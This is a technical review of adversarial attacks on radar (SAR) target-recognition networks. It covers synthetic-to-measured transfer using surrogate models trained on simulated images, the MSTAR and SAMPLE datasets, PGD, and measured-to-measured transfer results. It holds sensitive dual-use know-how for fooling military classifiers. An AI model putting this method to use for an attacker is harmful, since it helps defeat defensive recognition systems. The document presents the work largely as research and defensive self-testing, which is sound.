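# Transferability of adversarial attacks from synthetic to measured radar imagery

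## Radar images, target recognition and attacks through a surrogate model

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually carried on an aircraft or satellite, combines echoes received along a flight path into a high-resolution image. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns objects in these images to classes, such as vehicle types. Most current ATR research uses deep neural networks. A small, calculated change to an image's pixels can make these networks choose the wrong class, even where a person would notice little difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

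To calculate the change, an attacker normally needs either the network or data much like its training data. Owners of military recognition systems guard both. An attacker might still simulate radar images, train a separate network on them, use that network to calculate the change, and hope that it also works on the real system. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) named this setting synthetic-to-measured in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* and were, to their knowledge, the first to study it. The attack's chance of success depends a good deal on how closely the simulated radar images resemble real ones.

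### How a radar image forms

The moving antenna transmits a rapid series of microwave pulses and records the echoes. An echo's delay gives its position along one axis of the image, called range, which Sandia's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* describes as the line-of-sight distance from radar to target. The other axis, azimuth, runs along the flight path. Because the antenna moves past the scene, echoes from different points along the path have different Doppler shifts. In a step called focusing, a processor uses the pattern of shifts over many pulses to separate these echoes. The result is a grid of complex numbers, each with a magnitude (the strength of the echo) and a phase (its fine timing). *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that one can discard the phase and keep a greyscale picture of the magnitude.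 Most ATR networks take that picture as input.

A vehicle in a radar image looks little like its photograph. Smooth surfaces reflect the pulse away from the radar and appear dark, while rough ones scatter some of it back and appear brighter. Flat plates facing the antenna and right-angled corners between two or three surfaces return far more energy than other shapes. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) describe simple shapes like these, and their mirror images in the ground, as the dominant effects in a vehicle's radar signature. They appear in the image as a handful of bright points, called scattering centres. A scattering centre can be visible even if it is much smaller than the radar's resolution, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*.

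Waves also bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, so the soil's roughness and composition alter the vehicle's bright points. The vehicle blocks the pulses from reaching a strip of ground behind it, and this strip appears as a dark shadow.

The rest of the picture has a grainy texture called speckle. Each pixel sums the echoes of many small scatterers within one patch of ground, which reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phases. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR* distinguishes speckle from noise because speckle repeats under identical acquisition conditions and noise does not. A simulator can imitate the statistics of speckle but cannot realistically reproduce the exact grain of a given field, since that would require the position of every stone and blade of grass.

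A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle of view, because turning the vehicle by a few degrees exposes different corners to the radar. An open hatch, a rotated turret or a missing fuel tank also changes the image. Camus and colleagues conclude that nobody can collect enough measured images to cover all the combinations, and that simulation is the only workable way to build training sets that do.

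### How researchers compute a synthetic image

A synthetic image starts from a 3D model of the vehicle, a mesh of small flat facets to which the modeller assigns materials with known electrical properties. Software then calculates how the radar's waves scatter from the mesh. Full-wave methods do this accurately but take too long for a large set of images, so most simulators for ATR use approximations that hold when the wavelength is much shorter than the object. Camus and colleagues test the Salsa simulator, which traces rays as they bounce from facet to facet and computes the reflected field at the last facet each ray strikes.

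The next stage turns scattering into an image in one of two ways. The slower method imitates the real radar by computing the echo of each pulse along the flight path, often hundreds or thousands of them, and focusing the result with the usual processing. The faster method calculates the scattering once, for the midpoint of the path, and places the returns directly on the image grid. It then applies the sensor's transfer function, which spreads each ideal point into a blur with the right resolution and side lobes (faint copies beside a bright point), and adds thermal noise. This method leaves out effects that build up as the antenna moves, such as gradual shadowing and defocusing, but Salsa used it to produce 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

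For the background, Salsa places the vehicle on a mesh with random bumps so that radar reflections between the vehicle and the ground are not unrealistically regular.

Every stage of the simulation introduces some difference from a measured image, which is formed from echoes that a real radar recorded. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes these differences for the field's main paired dataset, which US researchers built. The simulated ground is flat, statistically rough and empty, without the different soil types, slopes, rocks and plants of real ground. The vehicle models are ideal and lack the dents, dirt and manufacturing variations of real vehicles. The scattering calculation is also approximate. These differences are large enough that a network trained only on synthetic images recognises measured ones considerably less well.

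### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct class. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is a small array of pixel changes called a perturbation. A perturbation usually counts as small if it changes no pixel by more than a set limit, the perturbation budget ε. Peng and colleagues use ε = 16/255 in their main experiments, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. That is about 6% of the full range, or 16 steps on a greyscale of 256 levels.

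A search for misclassification alone is awkward, because the output class stays the same until it suddenly flips. Attack algorithms maximise a smooth quantity instead:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any one pixel.

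Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to approach this maximum, although in this use it climbs the loss rather than descending it. One step takes the current image xₜ to

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by α. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Peng and colleagues take ten steps with α = ε/8, so without the projection, ten steps in the same direction would change a pixel by 1.25ε.

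The step requires a gradient, and a gradient requires a network whose internal weights are available. This is why researchers sort attacks by access:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model (the recognition model under attack) with its architecture and weights, and computes the gradient on it directly.
- In a query-based attack, the attacker lacks the weights but can submit images to the victim and use its outputs to guide the search.
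- In a transfer-based attack, the attacker uses neither. It trains a surrogate model of its own, computes the perturbation there, and applies the result to the victim.

The third kind works only if a direction that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the victim's. The PGD step does not guarantee this, so success against the surrogate is weak evidence of success against any other model.

### Measured-to-measured and synthetic-to-measured transfer

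Transfer attacks on SAR systems differ in the data used to train the surrogate. In this section, f is the victim model, g is the surrogate, m is a measured image, and s is a synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same view. The symbol A stands for any attack algorithm, such as PGD, that takes a model, an image, a class and a budget and produces a perturbation.

In measured-to-measured (M2M) transfer, the surrogate and the victim both learn from measured images, usually from the same dataset. The attacker computes δ = A(g, m, y, ε) on the image it wants to alter, and the attack succeeds if f(m + δ) ≠ y. In synthetic-to-measured (S2M) transfer, the surrogate learns only from synthetic images. The attacker computes δ = A(g, s, y, ε) on the synthetic image s and adds it to the measured image m, with the same criterion for success.

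| | M2M | S2M |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's training images | Measured | Synthetic |
| Victim's training images | Measured | Measured |
| Image on which the attacker computes δ | Measured image m | Synthetic image s |
| Image to which the attacker adds δ | The same image m | Measured partner of s |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of perturbed test images that the victim misclassifies. Peng and colleagues also classify white-box attacks on a measured-data victim as M2M, since these too depend on guarded material. Only the narrower sense of M2M, which involves a separate surrogate, allows a fair comparison with S2M.

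A synthetic-to-measured (S2M) attack could perform poorly for either of two reasons. The surrogate is trained on synthetic images, so its gradient may differ from the target model's even when both are computed on the same measured image. The attacker also computes the surrogate's gradient on a synthetic image, so the resulting perturbation may be less effective when added to a measured one.

### Why study the harder setting

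The argument for S2M is that it is more realistic than most earlier work on transfer between SAR models, which trained the surrogate and the victim on the same data distribution, often on the same public training set. Peng and colleagues object that such experiments reveal little about a deployed system whose owner protects both the model and the measured images. If an attacker could obtain the victim's training data, the owner would have a larger security problem than adversarial examples. A military recogniser also has no public interface to query.

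In the setting Peng and colleagues describe, the S2M attacker wants a hostile radar to misidentify its vehicles. It knows these vehicles well enough to build accurate 3D models of them, and it can describe the terrain around them. It also needs the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry. Peng and colleagues suggest that intelligence and received signals could supply these, but their main experiments do not test this assumption.

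S2M is only partly realistic. It removes the attacker's access to the victim's data and weights, but the formula f(m + δ) still adds a precise change to the pixels of the victim's own measured image. An outsider who has never seen that image has no obvious way to edit it, so the attacker would have to produce the change physically, by altering the echoes that reach the radar. A purely digital experiment measures how fragile the classifier is, but does not show whether anyone can alter the echoes in this way.

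That narrower question still matters to the people who run such classifiers. Peng and colleagues present S2M partly as a tool for defence. An organisation knows its own vehicles, radar and recognition software, so it can simulate the vehicles, train a surrogate on the result and attack its own system as a well-informed adversary would. It could also run white-box tests, which would give a result closer to the worst case, but the S2M test estimates how exposed the system is to someone who never obtained its data. A high success rate is a clear warning, but a low one is harder to interpret because it may result from a weak surrogate or a poor simulation as easily as from a robust victim.

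### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Nearly all of this research uses two datasets. The older, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), is a collection of measured images from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe it in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. The public images come from two campaigns, near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both used a Sandia National Laboratories X-band sensor, with a wavelength of about 3 cm and a resolution of one foot. The public release holds 17,096 small images (chips) of eleven types of object, most of them military vehicles of Soviet design. The depression angles (how far below the horizontal the radar looks) are mainly 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated physical attacks,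 notes that the images at each depression angle show the target from closely spaced directions around the full circle.

The standard test uses ten vehicle classes, with 3,671 training images at 17 degrees and 3,203 test images at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99% on it, but this overstates how well they recognize vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removes the vehicle altogether, then trained and tested a modern network on the remaining border of ground. The network still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had traced the effect to clutter (the echoes from the surrounding ground) that the training and test images share.

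This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a simulator to imitate a victim model trained on MSTAR. If the victim relies partly on the texture of one particular field, a surrogate trained on simulated ground cannot learn the same cue, and its perturbations may miss pixels that matter to the victim. This matters less in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, who crop every image to its central 64 by 64 pixels. The crop removes most of the region where Shaya found the cue but leaves some clutter close to the vehicle.

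The synthetic images in the comparison come from SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. Its public portion has 1,345 pairs, each with one measured and one synthetic image of the same vehicle from the same view. The views span azimuths of 10 to 80 degrees and elevations of 14 to 17 degrees. Over flat ground, elevation at the target equals depression at the radar. US government agencies and their contractors have access to a larger version.

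The ten vehicles are the 2S1, BMP2, BTR70, M1, M2, M35, M60, M548, T72 and ZSU-23/4, with 96 to 178 pairs each. Each class contains one physical vehicle with one serial number. The measured images come from the MSTAR programme, but not all of them are in the public MSTAR release. Wise and colleagues' inventory of that release lists none of the five American types (the M1, M2, M35, M60 and M548).

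SAMPLE's makers wanted the two halves to match as closely as possible, so that researchers could study whatever difference remained. They corrected errors in the 3D models from the original MSTAR programme, then repeatedly adjusted doors, hatches and small equipment until each model agreed with photographs and reports from the measurement campaign. Even parts of that size affect the echo at a wavelength of 3 cm. They also copied MSTAR's collection settings, pixel spacing and image-formation method. They paid less attention to the background. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a study of recognition across the two halves, notes that the synthetic ground is a uniform random surface whose speckle and brightness differ visibly from those of the measured ground.

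These conditions favour an attacker. Camus and colleagues call the close matching a very favourable scenario that is unlikely in operation, where the vehicle on the ground may differ considerably from the 3D model. They add that the public data cover less than a fifth of all azimuths and omit the head-on and side-on views, which may be the hardest to classify. They also note that no class includes a second variant of its vehicle.

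According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE's makers shifted each measured image so that its vehicle sits exactly where it does in the matching synthetic image. This requires knowing in advance which images match, and therefore which vehicle the measured image shows. In an S2M test, the shift also places a perturbation computed on a synthetic gun barrel or hull corner over the same part of the measured vehicle. An attacker without the measured image would have to guess that position.

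## Recognition tests: how models trained on synthetic images read measured ones

Researchers were training networks on synthetic radar images and testing them on measured ones well before Peng and colleagues used such networks for attacks. These tests, which involve no attacker, count how many measured images a network recognises after training only on synthetic ones. The result is a rough measure of how well synthetic images substitute for real ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls the difference between the two kinds of image the "synthetic/measurement gap" and argues that better 3D models and more careful simulation settings can reduce it.

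### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap comes from errors in the 3D model. At a wavelength of 3 cm, moving a surface 7.5 mm towards the radar shortens the wave's round trip by half a wavelength, which reverses the phase of the echo. Errors in ready-made models are far larger. For *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, researchers at the French simulation company Scalian DS took one 3D model from the internet for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles and compared them with photographs, radar images and a manual. The D7 bulldozer model was 30 cm too long and had its blade raised, while the real bulldozer's blade had been on the ground. The ZIL-131 truck model was 40 cm too long and lacked the front winch and rear bumper. On the BTR-60 troop carrier model, parts at the rear were too high and produced corner reflections that do not appear in the measured images.

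The simulator then simplifies how waves scatter. Scalian's older simulator, MOCEM, searches the 3D model for simple shapes such as plates and corners, calculates each one's echo from a formula, and normally follows a wave through at most three bounces. Salsa, the company's newer ray tracer, is not limited to simple shapes, and Scalian set it to follow up to five bounces. For the training images, Scalian configured neither simulator to calculate how waves bend around edges.

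The simulated ground also affects recognition, even when the vehicle stays the same. In one of Scalian's tests, a network trained on images with a simulated ground reflectivity of −15 decibels, close to MSTAR's real average, recognised 43.06% of measured images. At −20 decibels, accuracy fell to 25.53%. Someone without measured images would have to guess this setting.

SAMPLE's makers carefully matched its synthetic and measured halves, but Peng and colleagues found that the halves still differ in the mean and standard deviation of their pixel values, which describe an image's overall brightness and contrast. They attribute the difference to limits in the electromagnetic calculation, the data processing and the image-formation algorithm. These two statistics don't show where in an image the difference lies, which matters because a network could adjust fairly easily to a uniform change in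 brightness but would have more trouble with a misplaced bright point.

In *A Frequency-Coupled Latent Space Facilitates Synthetic-to-Measured SAR Image Translation*, Liao, Wang and colleagues describe the gap in more detail by splitting each SAMPLE image into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine grain. The synthetic images had too much power at low and lower-middle frequencies. The ratio of synthetic to measured power peaked at 2.2, for patterns that repeat about every 29 pixels. All ten vehicles showed the same excess. The simulator's errors therefore extend beyond speckle to the coarse structure that a network would use to tell vehicles apart.

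### Training on SAMPLE's synthetic images alone

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich et al. (2021) trained networks only on SAMPLE's synthetic images and tested them on its measured ones. They also tried several standard techniques for making a network less dependent on the details of its training set. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) recognised 63.84% of the measured images.

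The largest improvement came from adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of the training images and using dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step. Together these raised accuracy to 88.28%, though the published comparison does not separate their effects. A plausible reason for the improvement is that noise hides fine detail that the simulator gets wrong, and dropout keeps the network from relying on a few such details. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class, raised accuracy to 91.09%, and averaging the predictions of several networks raised it to almost 95% for the best combinations.

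They also tried adversarial training, which was developed as a defence against attacks, to improve recognition of measured images. At each step, an algorithm such as PGD perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy from 63.84% to 76.78%, but it added only about one percentage point when combined with noise and dropout.

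The Scalian researchers suspected that the close match between SAMPLE's synthetic and measured images explained much of this success, so they repeated the experiments under two harder conditions. In the first, they kept SAMPLE's synthetic training images but undid the alignment of the measured test images and added MSTAR images of other individual T72s and BMP2s to the test set. In the second, they trained on MOCEM images made from their imperfect 3D models and tested on the standard MSTAR test set, which covers the full circle of viewing directions. They also tried randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels so that the network would not depend on a vehicle's exact position. The table gives the ResNet-18's average accuracy on measured images.

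| Training method | SAMPLE as released | SAMPLE, unaligned and with extra vehicles | MOCEM images, tested on MSTAR | MOCEM images with random shifts, tested on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.84% | 33.55% | 23.52% | 43.06% |
| Adversarial training | 76.78% | 39.71% | 27.20% | 54.48% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28% | 46.90% | 21.00% | 30.01% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.09% | 47.87% | 20.34% | 31.42% |

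The best method on SAMPLE lost 43 points when only the test images changed. The new images differed in both alignment and vehicles, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Random shifts during training recovered seven of those points, which suggests that position was only part of the problem.

Noise and dropout helped a lot on SAMPLE, but they did worse than ordinary training in the MOCEM tests, where the 3D models did not match the vehicles. Only adversarial training clearly helped there. A method's success on SAMPLE is therefore poor evidence that it will work with a less accurate simulation.

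The Scalian researchers also noticed that all the networks trained normally, with no sign during training that they would fail on measured images. An S2M attacker, who has no measured images to check against, would likewise be unable to tell a good surrogate from a bad one by how well it learned its synthetic training set.

### Varying the simulation

When the real ground, noise level or vehicle position is unknown, engineers can train a model on many possibilities and hope that the real conditions fall among them. This is called domain randomisation. Scalian's version gave each image a new resolution, ground brightness, noise level and position in every pass through the training set. It also deleted half of the vehicle's brightest points at random, because a real vehicle's bright points will differ from those of an imperfect 3D model.

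With adversarial training and an average over ten larger networks, this approach reached 75.34% accuracy on MSTAR. In a simpler version with one ResNet-18, removing adversarial training cut accuracy from 66.70% to 50.48%. The adversarial training used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step along the gradient. This helped more than PGD, which takes many small steps.

More simulated images also helped. On a smaller test with five vehicle types, accuracy rose from 64.08% to 78.82% when the training set grew from 386 images to 2,215. An attacker with a simulator could add images in the same way.

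Some of the accuracy loss usually blamed on simulators seems to come from differences between real vehicles of the same type. The same researchers trained a network on measured images of one T72 and tested it on that tank and others. Accuracy averaged 93.44% on the tank it had trained on and 71.59% on the others. For the BMP2, it fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. This evidence is limited because it covers only two vehicle types.

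### Comparing simulators on MSTAR

The effect of the simulator is hard to isolate because research groups usually also differ in their 3D models, networks and test images. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, held these constant. They generated one training set with MOCEM and another with Salsa, using the same 3D models and materials and depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees. They then trained networks on each set with an improved version of the 2022 method. On MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees, the MOCEM networks scored 80.58% and the Salsa networks 86.35%.

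MOCEM's score was already higher than in 2022. The researchers attribute about four points of improvement to placing the simulated echoes on a finer grid before reducing the image to its final size, since real scatterers are rarely exactly in the centre of a pixel.

Training on both simulators' images together gave 87.91% accuracy. The researchers had expected the two simulators' errors to balance each other. The further gain of 1.6 points, which they call significant, amounts to only about 50 of the 3,203 test images. In the 2022 work, different combinations of networks trained by the same method ranged from 74.43% to 76.24%, a spread slightly larger than this gain. The difference of nearly six points between the simulators is more convincing.

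In their later work on Salsa, Camus and colleagues looked at the reflections between vehicle and ground, which engineers call electromagnetic coupling. They simulated the same 21,600 views with no coupling, with a flat ground, and with nine rough surfaces that ranged from tarmac to extremely rugged terrain. They trained three networks on each version and averaged their scores on MSTAR:

- Without coupling, accuracy was 77.93%.
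- A perfectly flat ground raised it to 79.43%.
- The rough surfaces gave between 82.34% and 86.42%, with the best result from moderately rough bare soil.

A simulator that leaves out these reflections, or makes the ground too smooth, therefore loses up to 8.5 points. Changing the soil's moisture made little difference.

An S2M attacker could not use these results to choose the best surface, because the attacker does not have the measured test images. The researchers avoided the choice by picking one of the nine surfaces at random each time an image entered training. Individual networks then averaged 86.5%, matching the best single surface, and an average over five networks reached 87%. MSTAR is a weak test of this approach because, according to the researchers, its vehicles stood on the same field. They had to use simulated test images to check other grounds. On these images, networks trained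 on a single surface lost an average of 3.67 points when the ground changed.

They also tested coarser ray tracing. Accuracy stayed near 85% when each ray covered a square between 1 mm and 1 cm wide. With squares 10 cm wide, the vehicles' signatures were visibly degraded, but the networks still recognised 79.5% of the measured images. Accuracy fell sharply only at about 32 cm, to 41.55%.

Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025), in *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, studied 3D-model error more directly by moving a model's vertices by random amounts before simulating its images. The altered models represented a target known only from a few photographs or uncertain intelligence. The target was SLICY, an MSTAR test object built from basic radar reflectors, whose simple shapes make it easier to see which features a network uses. Random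 displacements represent real mistakes incompletely because they roughen every surface a little, whereas Scalian's models had whole parts that were missing, too large or in the wrong position. Changing one part at a time, such as raising the bulldozer's blade or removing the truck's winch, would better test the errors an attacker is likely to make.

The simulator comparisons on MSTAR all come from Scalian DS, which develops both products, with funding from the French defence ministry. Camus and colleagues do report similar results from a blind test with a different radar and different targets, but they give no accuracy figures for it. In that test, the people who made the synthetic images and trained the networks had never seen the measured images.

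None of Scalian's training methods uses measured images, so an S2M attacker could use any of them. The methods do assume some knowledge of the radar, because Scalian gave its simulators the resolution, noise level and other characteristics of the MSTAR sensor. Recognition could suffer if those settings were wrong.

### Translating synthetic images with the help of measured ones

Other methods alter finished synthetic images to look like measured ones. They can close most of the gap, but they must be trained on real measured images.

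Liao and colleagues translate synthetic images into measured-style ones with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works in many small steps. During training, the model receives a synthetic image and its measured partner from SAMPLE, compresses both, and learns a path from the first to the second. A trainable filter strengthens or weakens individual spatial frequencies along the way. Once trained, the model needs only a synthetic image as input. Translation cut the average power difference between synthetic and measured images from 1.71 decibels to 0.19 across the frequencies that contain nearly all of the measured images' variation.

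The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on the translated images and tested it on measured images from a different elevation. It recognised 98.12% of them, compared with 47.89% after training on the original synthetic images and 98.86% after training on measured ones. The translator had a considerable advantage because it had been trained on the measured partner of every image it translated, so some of its output may be memorised from those partners.

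In a harder test without this advantage, the researchers trained the translator on five vehicle types and used it on the other five. Accuracy was 93.92% with translation and 68.89% without it. When the viewing angles were also new, the figures were 88.79% and 43.85%, though that test set had only 123 images. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR*, earlier translators built on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, reached almost 95% accuracy but could not handle vehicle types absent from their training.

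The untranslated score of 47.89% is about 16 points below the 63.84% that Inkawhich and colleagues obtained with the same architecture and dataset. The size of the gap therefore depends on how researchers trained the network as well as on the images.

An S2M attacker cannot use this kind of translation because it requires measured images. But the results on new vehicle types suggest that someone with measured images of a few other vehicles, taken by the same radar, might be able to train a translator on them and apply it to simulations of the vehicle of interest. That attacker would have more data than S2M allows but less than the victim's full training set. The held-out vehicles in Liao and colleagues' test came from the same measurement programme as the others, so the test does not show whether such a translator would work with images from a different radar or site.

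### What recognition accuracy implies for an attack

A surrogate's accuracy on measured images is only indirectly related to how well it will attack a victim trained on them. An S2M attacker computes the gradient on a synthetic image, so the surrogate's ability to classify measured ones plays no part in the calculation.

Better recognition need not mean better transfer, because the two tasks also depend on different properties of a network. Recognition requires the correct class to have the highest score, while the effect of a perturbation depends on how the scores change as each pixel becomes brighter or darker. Suppose one network identifies a T72 by its turret and another by the front edge of its hull. Both could classify every image correctly, yet a perturbation that disguises the turret might not affect the second network.

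In Salsa's coarse-ray result, accuracy fell by only a few points while the simulated signatures visibly deteriorated, so a good score does not guarantee that a simulator gets individual pixels right. Pixel errors can matter for attacks because a perturbation, unlike a class label, has a value for every pixel. Accuracy is also poor at separating victim networks from one another. The eleven that Peng and colleagues attacked all scored between 99.78% and 100% on measured images, so any difference in how easily they are fooled must come from something accuracy does not measure.

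Poor recognition is more informative, because a surrogate that misclassifies most measured images has probably learned features that those images lack, and a perturbation that targets such features is likely to fail on them. The recognition tests also identify conditions that an attack experiment ought to vary, especially the vehicle's position in the image, the accuracy of the 3D model and the reflections from the ground. The best recognition method lost nearly half its accuracy when Scalian's researchers relaxed SAMPLE's alignment and its close match between 3D model and vehicle. A perturbation computed on SAMPLE's synthetic images could depend just as much on that alignment and close match.

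## Transfer experiments that use only measured images

Most evidence on transfer between radar classifiers comes from measured-to-measured (M2M) experiments, in which the attacker also has real radar images. Researchers typically train several networks on MSTAR's standard training set and pick one as the surrogate. They perturb MSTAR's test images to fool the surrogate, then count how many of these images also fool the other networks. Success rates can be high, but the surrogate and the victim differ little except in architecture (the type and arrangement of a network's layers).

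### One training set, several architectures

In *TAN*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained six common architectures on MSTAR and used each one in turn as the surrogate against the other five. The training set had 2,747 images and the test set had 2,426. Each of the ten classes contained a single physical vehicle, which appeared in both sets.

They compared their own attack, the transferable adversarial network (TAN), with several standard ones. One of these, MI-FGSM, resembles PGD but adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step, so that one unusual gradient does not divert the search. TAN trains a generator, a network that alters an image in a single pass. A second network, the attenuator, learns at the same time to weaken the generator's changes, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to undo.

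The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks still recognised after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Before any attack, the six networks averaged 97.42%. The figures for the other five networks are simple means of the published results.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM: surrogate itself | MI-FGSM: other five networks | TAN: surrogate itself | TAN: other five networks |
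|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.00% | 18.9% | 1.90% | 8.7% |
| ResNet50 | 0.95% | 20.0% | 3.34% | 9.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.04% | 26.0% | 3.83% | 15.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.00% | 33.9% | 0.82% | 15.5% |
| MobileNet | 8.29% | 58.8% | 2.72% | 15.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 0.00% | 64.5% | 3.46% | 19.6% |

When MI-FGSM used ShuffleNet as the surrogate, ShuffleNet recognised none of the attacked test images, but the other five networks still recognised almost two thirds of them. When DenseNet121 was the surrogate, it also recognised none, and the attack was far more successful on the other networks. An attacker who cannot test the victim network could not tell these two cases apart.

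Across all 30 pairs of surrogate and victim, the victims recognised an average of 37.0% of images after MI-FGSM and 14.0% after TAN. After the best of the six standard attacks, they recognised 31.2%. TAN's advantage was largest with the two compact networks, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were the worst surrogates for MI-FGSM. Once trained, TAN was also faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per image compared with 0.010. But its generator must first learn from a collection of images, so measured data help a TAN attacker train both the surrogate and the generator.

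### Making a perturbation depend less on its surrogate

Researchers usually attribute failed transfer to overfitting, because the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Most new methods are designed to prevent this by changing what the attack computes its gradient on or which part of the network it targets.

Members of Peng and colleagues' group published the Speckle Variant Attack in 2022. It changes the image's speckle pattern, a property specific to radar, as the attack proceeds, so that the perturbation does not depend on one particular pattern. It also locates the vehicle's region of the image and places the perturbation there.

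Lin, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Shallow-Feature Attack on SAR Images*, instead disturb the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. They argue that networks with different architectures learn similar early features. Their method estimates which of these features matter most to the surrogate's decision by randomly hiding parts of the image many times and averaging the gradients. It then alters the image so that these features resemble those of another vehicle type.

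Lin and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which succeed only if the victim chooses one particular wrong class, here the BTR-60 troop carrier. They used four surrogates and eight victims, all trained on MSTAR. With AlexNet as the surrogate and ResNet50 as the victim, MI-FGSM succeeded on 5.12% of images. Adding the speckle method raised this to 6.58%, and adding the shallow-feature method instead raised it to 11.12%. Across all the tests, the shallow-feature method beat the ordinary gradient attacks by an average of 3.73 percentage points and the speckle versions by 1.71. The speckle method's average advantage over the ordinary attacks was therefore only about two points, though these figures come from researchers promoting a competing method.

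Other methods compute gradients on transformed copies of the image, in the hope that a perturbation that still works after the transformations will also work on a different network. *Enhancing Transferability with Intra-Class Transformations and Inter-Class Nonlinear Fusion on SAR Images* (2024) combines transformations within a class with nonlinear mixing of images from different classes. Transformations designed for photographs have had mixed results on radar images. In Du and colleagues' experiments, randomly resizing and padding the image lowered the victim networks' average accuracy from 37.0% to 33.6%, but accuracy was 37.9% under an attack that used copies at several brightness scales.

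Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, combined several transformations with an ensemble, which attacks a group of surrogates at once. The attacked networks' average accuracy fell to 8.96%, an improvement of 2.25 points over other methods. They then searched for settings that also kept the altered image visually close to the original. With the compromise they chose, accuracy was 28.81%, so much of the attack's strength came from changes that made the image look less like the original.

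An ensemble attack can overstate transfer if the ensemble includes the victim network. Lin and colleagues note that earlier ensemble tests often did this, and they excluded the victim from theirs. Their four-network ensemble raised the shallow-feature method's average success by only about 0.88 points over single surrogates.

They also found that attacks transferred better from shallow surrogates to deep victims than from deep surrogates to shallow victims. In Du and colleagues' study, however, the best surrogates were two deep networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so neither supports a general rule about which architecture makes the best surrogate.

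Nearly all of these networks are convolutional, which means they apply small filters across the image. *MAS-PD* extends the work to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one, a mechanism called attention. Its attack skips the gradient through the attention mechanism and randomly drops patches at each step. The test includes both kinds of network, which differ more in architecture than two convolutional networks do, but the images still come from MSTAR.

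### Targeted transfer

Making the victim assign images to a particular wrong class is harder than causing any error. Du and colleagues measured the percentage of images that the victim assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Across the 30 pairs, this averaged 33.2% for MI-FGSM and 63.7% for TAN. It was 10% before the attack, apparently because each of the ten classes served as the target in turn and images that belonged to the target class were included in the count.

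These rates are far above the 5.12% that Lin and colleagues obtained with MI-FGSM on one pair of networks. Both studies used MSTAR, but their networks, target classes and attack settings differed. A success rate means little without those details, even when two studies use the same algorithm and dataset.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, use contrastive learning to make perturbations generalise from a source model to unseen victim models, and they report a significant improvement. Contrastive learning normally trains a network to give related images similar internal representations and unrelated images different ones. Zheng and colleagues describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to explore transferable targeted attacks on SAR models, although Lin and Du had each tested targeted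 transfer two years earlier.

### Vehicle, shadow and background

In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) asked which part of a radar image matters most for transfer. They used SARBake, a public set of outlines, to divide MSTAR images into vehicle, shadow and speckled background. They then applied four standard attacks to each region separately, with VGG16 as the surrogate and seven other networks as victims.

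Averaged over the four attacks and seven victims, the success rates were:

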